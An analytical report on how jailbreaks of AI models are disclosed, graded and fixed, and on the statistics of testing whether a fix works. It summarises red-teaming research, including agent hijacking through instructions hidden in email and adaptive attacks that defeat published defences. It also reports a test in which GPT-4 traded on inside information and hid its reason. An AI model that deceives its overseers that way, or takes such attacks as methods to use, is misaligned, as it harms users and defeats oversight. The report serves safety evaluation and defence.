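Deployers lost access to the model on June 12, when Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Most of them seem to have learned about the fix from the public notice of June 30, a day before access returned. The notice described the technique in general terms, gave the 99% figure and warned that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. But Amazon, which offers Fable 5 through its cloud service, had the prompts because its staff had written them.

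Anthropic made most of the important decisions here. It judged the jailbreak minor, measured how well its own fix worked and chose what to tell the public.

### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would take several of these decisions away from the developer. Both have found jailbreaks. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI, so he knows the problem well, but his organisation might also gain from better reporting channels. They write that even FAR.AI deals with developers that dispute how severe a finding is, decide the timetable for repairs on their own and don't guarantee that they will act.

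They want NDAs to keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs. Once the developer has fixed the fault, or an agreed period has run out, a researcher could describe the work publicly at a high level. The agreement would also let the researcher tell governments and any other developers whose models have the same weakness. The proposal is a smaller change than their criticism of NDAs might suggest. The prompts would stay confidential after the fix, so it would not help a deployer that wanted to rerun the tests.

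Under the change in grading, each developer would publish its rules for judging severity in enough detail for an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity to work out whether a finding qualifies. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with the developer could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. A developer that kept marking down serious findings would therefore leave a public record of doing so. In biology, publishing detailed rules may be risky for the same reason as publishing a test's judging rule.

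They also want reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of contests that last a month or two and focus on one product. OpenAI's biological bounty already runs continuously. They ask developers to exchange jailbreak data routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data, and to publish how much they exchange.

In the longer term, an independent clearing-house would handle the whole process. It would verify the identity of people who report jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak with outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. An embargo would give the developers a reasonable period to repair their models. After the embargo, the clearing-house would pay the finder a bounty funded by the developers and help the finder publish an account of the jailbreak. It would also publish the number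 and severity of jailbreaks for each model and the time taken to fix them. It could also store shared data for training classifiers.

Time to fix is the most valuable of these statistics because outsiders can't measure it for a hosted model that changes without notice. But the plan depends on developers joining, and they have a reason not to if their competitors stay out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask each developer only to signal that it would adopt a shared severity scale if its competitors did. They also don't include deployers among those the clearing-house would notify, although deployers rely on the repair.

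### What existing schemes release

Several organisations already release some information and hold back the rest. CERT/CC publishes notes such as the one from 2025 on two jailbreaks that affected many chatbots. Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, and *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes its public records. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranges exchanges between large developers under the agreement outlined in its *FMF Information Sharing*. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched the newest scheme, FLARE-AI, on July 1 so that a researcher could send one report to many recipients (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

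| Scheme | Who gets the full prompts | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC note | CERT/CC and, at least in part, the notified vendors | The technique in general terms, affected services, vendors' replies and dates |
| 0DIN | Anyone, for approved records | For most records, a summary, the model, the type of flaw and the finder's name |
| Fable 5 channel on HackerOne | Anthropic, and other affected developers if the finder tells them | What the finder publishes after agreeing the timing |
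| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, when another member shares them | General progress reports |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients chosen by the reporter | Nothing directly, though a recipient may publish |

The main strength of the CERT Coordination Center note is that it shows which vendors sent no statement. Each vendor's entry gives the date the center notified it, any statement it sent and whether each jailbreak affects it. For example, the center notified Meta on March 18, 2025, and had received no statement from the company when it published the note more than five weeks later. The technical information is less reliable. The overview lists DeepSeek among the services that both jailbreaks affect, but DeepSeek's entry marks it as not affected by the first. The overview also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but Microsoft has no entry. The center may have had good reasons for these differences,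 but the note does not explain them to deployers.

0DIN decides how much of each record to publish, and every reader sees the same material. Most records contain only general information. Thal says a small group of approved records also includes the prompts, the responses that confirmed the flaw, versions adapted to industries such as medicine and finance, and patterns for detecting the attack. 0DIN exports the whole collection every week under a licence that allows reuse, so approved records are published in full after a delay. A small clinic could try the medical version on its own chatbot as soon as a large company could, and so could an attacker. Thal expects the approved group to grow as more records clear 0DIN's review, but he doesn't explain what the reviewers look for.

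In its own posts about the Fable 5 channel, Anthropic mentions only that researchers can submit possible jailbreaks for review. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report the channel's more open terms, mention no separate rule for full prompts, so it may allow more than their own proposal would. Anthropic also plans to have a team monitor its key submission channels around the clock.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement comes closest to letting competitors see each other's tests. All the Forum's member firms signed it in March 2025, and it covers jailbreaks and other adversarial inputs. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this had supported their safety work. It described no particular repair and gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share most of their serious jailbreaks or only a few. Longpre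 and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but they may have been unable to see these confidential exchanges.

The Forum's membership also leaves gaps. In testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Mistral and X, whose services are in the CERT/CC note, are not members. A report of a jailbreak that works on all nine companies' models could therefore reach six of them through the Forum and miss the other three. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

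FLARE-AI could fill some of these gaps because the reporter decides who receives the report. Its form has six required fields and preselects likely recipients, including developers, government bodies and public databases, which the reporter can change. It is currently a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to accept reports directly. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 older reporting systems and found that nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

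FLARE-AI can also send reports to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts will review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Integrators build other companies' technology into their products, so many deployers would count as integrators. This is one of the few ways a deployer might hear about a jailbreak before the public does.

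The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors CERT/CC's notes, scheduled its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, to launch on September 17, 2026. After November 17, it will require all vulnerability reports meant for it to go through VINCE-NT, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. FLARE-AI connects to the older platform, VINCE, so a researcher who wants CISA to act may soon have to file a second report unless FLARE-AI adds VINCE-NT.

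### What the law allows developers to withhold

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's main law on advanced AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified version of such a model, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Large developers must also include summaries and results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A change to a classifier might not count as a substantial modification of the model, in which case the developer could fix a jailbreak without publishing a new report.

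The law also gives developers broad grounds to withhold prompts. According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. It could therefore leave out jailbreak prompts on grounds of public safety, but readers would learn that something was missing. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might discourage a developer from exaggerating how well a fix works.

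Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, officials may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This is a form of staged disclosure in which the government learns more than the public, but deployers do not receive the reports.

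In Europe, developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. The code's documentation rules are more useful to deployers. Developers that sign must give deployers the necessary information within 14 days, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay, and must update it when the model changes materially. The code only recommends making this information public, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act). A developer could probably meet its duty to inform deployers without handing over the prompts it used to test a fix.

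Section 2(d) of the US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, so it differs from the body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, although the two sound similar. The section doesn't mention jailbreaks or set rules on what the clearinghouse should publish or keep secret, and participation is voluntary. Anthropic has agreed to take part and has separately promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks.

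### Which deployers get the prompts

Staged disclosure works for deployers only if somebody decides which of them can be trusted with a working attack. None of the five schemes in the table has a published test for this. The closest example of a vetted group is the selected partners to whom Anthropic limited Mythos 5, for use in defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. After the export controls, Anthropic restored access first to US organisations that the government had approved, while other domestic and international partners waited. If the same people chose who could see jailbreak prompts, a small foreign company would probably be among the last to get access, however careful it was.

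Checking deployers one by one would also take a lot of work. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June partly because it had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time. A developer that can't quickly verify its customers' nationality will struggle to judge which of them can keep the tests confidential. It would have more time to decide who should receive the tests, but it would still have to check staff, security and contractors at each company.

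Large deployers have an advantage that doesn't depend on vetting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum because they develop models, but they also run cloud services where customers use Fable 5. Their staff may therefore see jailbreaks that a small company using the same model never sees. The Forum's agreement covers exchanges between firms as developers, and it isn't clear whether they may use what they receive to test their cloud products.

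Supporters of full publication have the better argument about small deployers. These deployers can read CERT/CC's notes and use 0DIN's approved records, and CERT/CC may contact some of them directly. But for a serious new jailbreak, they would usually get only a general description, which is rarely enough to test their own systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statistics would help them choose a supplier, but not check whether a badly written system prompt had undone the supplier's fix.

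### When a flaw has no full fix

An embargo is simplest when it can end once the weakness is repaired. This is often impossible with jailbreaks, because a fix may lower the bypass rate without removing the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave avoid an endless embargo by letting it end after a set period, even if the developer has not finished. They don't say how long the period should be, or how low the bypass rate must fall before a repair counts as a fix.

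Disclosure is hardest to schedule for the most serious flaws. Anthropic's draft severity scale lists a long wait for a repair as one reason to raise a jailbreak's score. An embargo that lasted until the repair would therefore hide some of the most serious flaws from the public the longest, but ending the embargo on a fixed date might reveal a method that still worked. Releasing only a high-level account would reduce this danger without removing it. For an open-weight model, an embargo that lasted until everyone had the fix might never end.

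A party that sets the disclosure date for a flaw it must repair has a conflict of interest. Anthropic, for instance, decides when finders of ordinary security flaws may publish. An independent coordinator can be firmer. CERT/CC published its note even though most vendors had sent no statement, so no vendor could delay it by failing to reply. But a common publication date gives vendors that learn of a flaw late less time to act, and X had less than half as long as Meta. Notifying every affected developer on the same day, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, would remove much of this unfairness, provided someone knows which developers are affected.

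### What happens if the prompts leak

Every additional person or company that holds a prompt adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6% with six holders and about 63% with 100. Real holders differ in how careful they are, but anyone sharing prompts with many deployers would have to assume that some will get out.

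Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no central store, and reporters can download their own copies and decide where to send them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing-house would be riskier, since it would collect submissions from many researchers and might host data that several developers use to train their classifiers. The risk may be worth taking if the clearing-house helps developers block a whole class of jailbreaks, but a single break-in could expose methods that work on many models.

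Leaks can also come from the finder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities and treat the case as a warning about vendors that threaten researchers or break their promises. Fairer terms might prevent some of these releases, but no contract can prevent them all.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say what should happen after a leak. Once attackers have a prompt, withholding it from deployers no longer protects anyone, and deployers need it more urgently. It would make sense for the clearing-house to end the embargo for deployers at once and send them the test cases, even if the developer had not finished its repair. To do that quickly, it would need to have a list of deployers and a way to reach them already in place when the leak happened.

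## Does passing the published tests show that a fix works?

Suppose that a deployer runs the published test cases on the repaired model and sees no failures. People can mean three different things when they say that the fix works. In the reading-club example, the developer may have blocked only the recorded conversations, in which the user claims to have finished the novel and asks for a summary. It may have blocked the technique, so that the assistant keeps the secret whatever excuse the user gives, and whether they want a summary, a quiz or a letter to a friend. Or it may have made the murderer's name impossible to get by any means, including tricks nobody has thought of yet.

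| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What a published test set contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The fix blocks the listed prompts | Repeated runs of those prompts on the old and new versions | Everything except access to the old version |
| The fix blocks the technique | Runs of many held-out variants | A pattern for writing the variants |
| Nobody can reach the harmful behaviour | No finite set of tests is enough, though failed attempts by skilled attackers help | Very little |

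A filter that looked for the exact wording of the published prompts would pass every published test but wouldn't stop anyone who changed a word. A claim that a fix blocks the technique therefore needs to be tested on held-out variants of those prompts. Tests can't prove that nobody can reach the harmful behaviour, though a single bypass would disprove it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that people keep inventing jailbreaks, so tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do with it.

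### Why the old version matters

A pass is evidence for the fix only if the old version failed the same test. If the old assistant already refused to write a quiz that gave away the murderer, the club learns nothing about the repair when the new one refuses too. Such a test may still catch later regressions. But a developer that mixed 90 prompts the old version already passed with ten it failed could report a 90% pass rate for a fix that did nothing.

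Developers also need to measure the old version's bypass rate with fresh runs, because researchers usually report only the prompts that worked. A researcher might try 1,000 prompts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, and send the developer the 100 or so that succeeded. If the developer changes nothing and runs those 100 again, about 90 will fail. The developer could then announce that the bypass rate had fallen from 100% to 10%, but the apparent improvement would be entirely due to chance.

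This example is extreme, but models' replies do vary a good deal from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Another AI model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, partly because the labelling model was inconsistent.

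Larsen used plain requests without jailbreaks, and large commercial models with filters may be either more stable or less stable than the models tested. Requests for copyrighted text caused much of the instability, while the 15 requests about self-harm were very stable. Still, anyone who runs each prompt once before a fix and once after should expect some prompts to change from a harmful answer to a refusal by chance, even if the fix did nothing.

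A modest test is enough to show an improvement when the old bypass rate was high. A fall from 60% to 2% is obvious after 50 independent attempts on each version. A fix for a rare failure is much harder to measure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur works for a security vendor, but the calculation is standard statistics.

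Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are harder than others for both versions to resist. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason. In his worked example, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third without any extra testing.

A deployer of a hosted model usually can't test the old version, because the developer has replaced it by the time the test cases arrive. The earlier bypass rate has to come from the developer or from an independent tester with access to both versions, such as the government researchers who tested Fable 5. Users of open-weight models can keep the old version and compare the two themselves.

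FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the paper by Bowen and colleagues, argues that developers should report results for both the safeguarded model and a version with no safeguards, which refuses nothing. The results for the second version are meant to show how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed. The version just before a fix is different because it normally has safeguards, though flawed ones.

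Bowen and colleagues had no access to unsafeguarded commercial models, so they used a test of chemistry knowledge as a substitute. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half, and the other three with fewer than 15%. On compliance alone, o1 and Gemini look equally safe, but someone who got past o1's safeguards would probably get better answers than someone who got past Gemini's. The models are now old, and the study was only a demonstration, with risk thresholds that the researchers call arbitrary.

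The seriousness of the bypasses that remain after a fix depends on what the model can do. A 1% bypass rate is much more serious in a model that can give accurate weapons advice than in one that would get the chemistry wrong. Comparing the old and repaired versions measures how well the fix works, and testing a version without safeguards shows how much a remaining bypass matters.

### What a clean pass proves

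Suppose the developer publishes 20 prompts with its fix. A deployer runs each one 15 times on the repaired model and gets no bypass in 300 runs. A low but nonzero bypass rate could easily produce the same result.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which here is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.

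But runs of the same prompt may not be independent evidence about the technique. In the extreme case where all 15 runs of a prompt always agree, the last 14 add no information, so the deployer has only 20 observations. The upper bound then becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

The right bound depends on the claim. For the average bypass rate of the 20 listed prompts, the bound is about 1%, because the deployer has run those prompts 300 times in total, each time in a new conversation. For the technique as a whole, the bound is between 1% and 14%, because the 20 prompts are a small sample of the many an attacker could write. This range assumes that the sample is random, but published prompts are rarely chosen at random, and the developer may have built its fix around them.

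Kaur gives a formula for the cases in between. With *m* runs of each prompt and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same prompt, the tester divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.1, the deployer's 300 runs count as about 125 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 2.4%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they count as fewer than 40, and the bound is about 8%. These figures are approximations. The deployer can't estimate *ρ* from a clean pass, because every run had the same result, but results from the old version could provide a rough estimate.

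The more familiar error bars don't help here, because the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero whenever there are no failures, whether the tester ran three attempts or 300. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles repeated answers by resampling all the runs of a question together. This method is generally sound, but if none of the original runs failed, every new sample would also contain no failures.

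Ignoring the grouping can cause large errors in ordinary tests too. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without accounting for the grouping. He also shows that repeating the same questions brings diminishing returns. A deployer with time for 300 runs would therefore learn more about the technique from running 300 different variants once each than from running 20 prompts 15 times each.

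Developers' reports often don't make clear what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The report counted four prompts out of 328 that had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one. In one of the four cases, about half the responses were harmful.

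The bound also depends on the judging rule. In JailbreakBench, Llama Guard missed about 60% of successful jailbreaks. If the deployer's judge missed the same share, independently from one run to the next, the 1% bound from 300 clean runs would rise to about 2.5%.

A poor judge can also produce false alarms. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated harmful requests word for word. The measured success rate was 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with an AI judge that assessed the content, and 42% in an informal human review. Even by the two lower figures, many requests got a harmful answer through repetition alone.

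A clean pass is especially weak evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur considers a test with 520 independent prompts, the size of one widely used public set, and calculates how strongly a clean result favors one possible failure rate over another twice as high. The result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and that rate could well be too high for a harm as serious as help with a biological weapon.

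### What a single bypass proves

One successful bypass does not refute a developer's claim that a fix blocks 99% of attempts. If the fix blocks exactly 99%, the chance of at least one bypass in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Five or more bypasses in 100 tries would be much stronger evidence against the claim, since that would happen less than 1% of the time if the claim were true and the tries were like the developer's own tests.

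The same calculation is less reassuring for security, because attackers need only one success and can often try again with little effort. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, researchers hid instructions in material an AI agent would read, such as an email, and measured how often the agent followed them. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts.

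If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The lower figure suggests that the agent resisted some tasks much more consistently than others, so an average across all tasks would not describe any of them well. The same grouping makes the clean pass on 20 prompts weaker evidence. Developers should report results for each kind of request as well as the overall rate.

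### Whether fixes carry over to new variants

The formulas for an upper bound assume that future attempts will resemble the tests. Attackers have good reason to try something else, so it also matters how well a fix built from a few known prompts works on others.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*, an early experiment with encouraging results. They took six known jailbreak strategies and prepared a modified version of each. The defender saw one or a few successful examples of each original strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests, and the researchers used these to build five defences. They applied each defence to GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all of which already had a safety classifier checking incoming prompts.

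The researchers then tested the defences on new harmful requests. Some used the original strategies, to check whether the defence worked beyond the exact prompts it had been given. Others used the modified versions, which the defender had not seen. The best defence retrained the classifier on the imitations. With one example of each strategy, it cut the bypass rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the modified ones.

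A simpler defence, which generated text patterns to match the attacks, also did well on the original strategies, cutting the bypass rate more than 15-fold after one example, but it did considerably worse on the modified ones. A deployer that tested only the original strategies might have thought both defences adequate. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier let through an average of about 12% of attacks over both sets, compared with about 1.3% when it had all of them.

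This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, at least if the jailbreaks in the class are similar. But Peng and colleagues chose the modified strategies themselves, and nobody studied the repaired classifier to design an attack against it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might find ways around it, and they warn that responding quickly is not enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

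Their check for over-blocking was also fairly easy to pass. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the test requests came from a general collection of ChatGPT conversations that they had also used to train the classifier. Harmless requests that closely resembled the jailbreaks would have been a harder test.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a small add-on trained on harmful requests reduced a model's jailbreak rate to zero for three known attack methods. This is more impressive than blocking a list of prompts, because the add-on wasn't trained on those three attacks. However, the researchers used Llama Guard to judge the responses, and a judge that misses jailbreaks can make a low rate look like zero. The three methods are also a small sample of what attackers might try.

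Results for safety classifiers are more worrying. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. For Granite Guardian, the gap was only 6.5 points.

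The new prompts were probably harder, since they hid the harm in context while the public ones were openly harmful. That could explain some of the gap, but not why one classifier's score fell so much more than another's on the same prompts. Qwen3Guard may have learned the style of the public prompts or trained on some of them. Either way, a buyer who ranked the classifiers by their public scores would have been badly misled.

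CAISI found a similar problem when it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new version resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the old one. CAISI and UK testers then used some of the test tasks to design attacks specifically for the new version, and tried those attacks on tasks they had held back. The strongest known attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, though the testers hadn't designed them for those.

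*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences it tested. In the original evaluations, attacks had near-zero success against most of the 12.

None of these later studies tested a fix that a developer had issued for a reported jailbreak. They make it plausible that a carefully built fix blocks close variants of an attack, but give little reason to think it will stop someone who studies the fix and designs a new attack.

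So a serious test of a fix also needs people trying to defeat it. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last response, has run one trial, not 100. But that trial can be very informative. Suppose a team's attacks break 90% of systems that have a certain weakness and 10% of those that don't. If the team fails against a repaired model, the odds that the weakness is gone rise ninefold. If the harm rate was 0.1% before the fix, a tester using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results for equally strong evidence that the rate had halved.

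A team is much less useful for this purpose if it breaks nearly every system, sound or not, or if it rarely breaks anything. Having the team attack the old version can help rule out the second problem, because if it couldn't break the model before the fix, its failure to do so afterwards means very little.

### A check that a deployer can run

A deployer usually can't afford a team of expert attackers, but it can do much better than running the published tests once. Suppose the reading club's supplier has announced a fix, and the club wants to know whether its own assistant has stopped revealing the endings of novels.

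The club should test the finished product, with its own system prompt, filters, search tools and temperature, because any of these could undo the fix or prevent the failure even if the fix doesn't. It should record the exact model version, the date and the settings. A hosted model can change during the test, so the club should repeat a few of the earliest prompts at the end. It should also decide in advance how many runs to make and what counts as a failure. Otherwise it will be tempted to stop when the results suit it, or to excuse a doubtful reply.

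It can then run each published prompt many times. Larsen found that for one model at low temperature, three runs matched the overall verdict from many runs more than 97% of the time, and that higher temperatures needed more runs. Those run counts are enough to show what a model usually does, but far too small to detect rare failures, since a prompt that succeeds one time in 50 would produce no bypass in three runs about 94% of the time.

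Most of the effort should go into held-out variants. The club might write 60, changing the novel, the excuse, the language and the kind of answer requested. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the bypass rate for similar variants is about 5%. This holds even if repeated runs of the same variant would always give the same result. Getting the bound below 1% would take about 300 variants. The club should keep its variants private, at least until it has finished with them, and should ask its supplier for permission before testing anything dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, even when it is done to improve safety.

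An assistant that refused to discuss novels at all would pass all of these tests. The club therefore also needs to test harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as asking which chapter to reread, whether the book has a sequel, or how a fairy tale ends when the rules allow it. If it can, the club should run the same requests before and after the fix, since a fix may block more harmless requests, as Anthropic warned about Fable 5's new classifier.

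Suppose the old assistant refused three of 100 harmless requests and the new one refuses 11. The club compares the responses one by one and finds that the new assistant refuses nine requests the old one answered, and answers one the old one refused. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The fix has probably caused some over-blocking, and the club can read the nine refusals to see whether its members would mind.

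Finally, the club needs to record which model gave each answer, in case the product reroutes blocked requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does. A safe answer from the weaker model shows that the filter blocked the request, but reveals little about how the main model would have responded. A harmful answer from the weaker model is still a bypass, because the user received it. If the request was harmless, a poor answer from the weaker model is a milder form of over-blocking, which the club would miss if it counted only refusals. If the service doesn't identify which model answered, the club should say so in its results.

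### What each view can claim

Supporters of publication can fairly argue that outsiders need the prompts to check even that a fix blocks the listed cases. The prompts also make it much easier to write good variants. But passing the public tests is weak evidence that the fix blocks the technique. To find out whether it does, some testers will have to keep their own variants secret, so publication works best if some tests stay private.

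Supporters of keeping tests private are right that unseen tests are more informative than a list the developer has studied and may later train on. But the developer has already seen the prompts in dispute, and that argument doesn't justify withholding the numbers needed to interpret its results. Anthropic's figure of over 99% would be much more useful with the number of different prompts, the number of runs of each, the judging rule and the old version's bypass rate on the same tests. An attacker would gain almost nothing from the counts and the old rate, and a general description of the judging rule would usually be safe too.

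An advantage of staged disclosure is that deployers given the prompts during the embargo could test the old version in their own products before it was replaced, then compare it with the new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal doesn't allow this, but their clearing-house could run a private set of variants on both versions. It could then publish the two bypass rates and the time the developer took to issue the fix. The developer would have to keep the old version available to the clearing-house until the tests were complete.

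## Do published tests stop measuring safety once models are trained on them?

After a developer trains a model on a published jailbreak prompt, the model should refuse that prompt, but its refusal is then weak evidence that it would refuse the same request worded differently. How much this undermines the test depends on how the prompt reached the model and how readers interpret the score.

### How a published prompt reaches a model

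Developers often deliberately train a model to refuse published prompts, usually along with many imitations, or use the same material to retrain a safety classifier. Both are legitimate repairs. The score is misleading only if the developer then reruns the same prompts and presents the result as evidence of how well the model resists attacks in general.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, runs benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tells anyone publishing results not to train on the test prompts, and to retract the results if the prompts turn up in the training data. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it would forbid training on the prompts from a reported jailbreak, which is the obvious way to repair it. A prompt can't serve as both training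 material and an unseen test, so somebody has to decide in advance which prompts to use for each.

Prompts also reach models by accident. Developers collect huge amounts of web text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that text may include published tests. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security filter, says public collections of attack prompts "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of every detector built on a modern general-purpose model. This is an inference from how widely the collections circulate. Because the overlap is accidental, a developer may not know to warn anyone about it.

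A developer can make a test less reliable without training on it, by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten candidate versions each have a true bypass rate of 5%, and the developer runs 200 public test cases once on each. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate among the ten will average about 2.8%. Picking that version is fine, but reporting its score would understate its bypass rate by almost half.

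*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedies fail to prevent it, and argues that keeping a test set private prevents only the direct kind, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. A private jailbreak will still be partly familiar to a model if the testers adapted it from a post that was already online, or if the model has trained on thousands of jailbreaks with the same structure. An assistant with web access might also find a published test while taking it.

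### The insider-trading prompt

In an experiment with one well-known prompt, Aithos Foundation found the reverse of the usual worry that models will pass published tests too easily. The prompt, which researchers first released in November 2023, puts an AI assistant in a situation where it could trade illegally on inside information. In the original research, GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid its reason.

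Aithos Foundation wrote 200 rewordings that it considered equivalent in meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It gave each prompt to each model 100 times, for a total of about 20,000 runs per model, and counted how often the model made the trade instead of refusing.

| Model | Failures on the published prompt | Failures on the rewordings |
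|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None |
| LLaMA 2 | Typical for a prompt of its length | More as the prompts get longer |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Close to the model's highest rate | High at similar lengths, usually lower at very different ones |
| Qwen 3 | About 31% | Similar at similar lengths, close to zero at very different ones |
| LLaMA 3.3 | Over 85% | About 1% when much shorter, otherwise high and variable |

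The article's detailed results don't support its summary's claim that LLaMA 3.3, like Qwen 3, correctly refused most of the equivalent prompts. LLaMA 3.3 reliably refused only the 50 much shorter rewordings, a quarter of the total.

Aithos Foundation concludes that published prompts can create blind spots when they enter training data. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no check of whether either model had trained on the prompt and no comparison with an otherwise identical model that hadn't. Both models' training data is recent enough to include the prompt, but so is Claude Sonnet 4's, and that model never failed.

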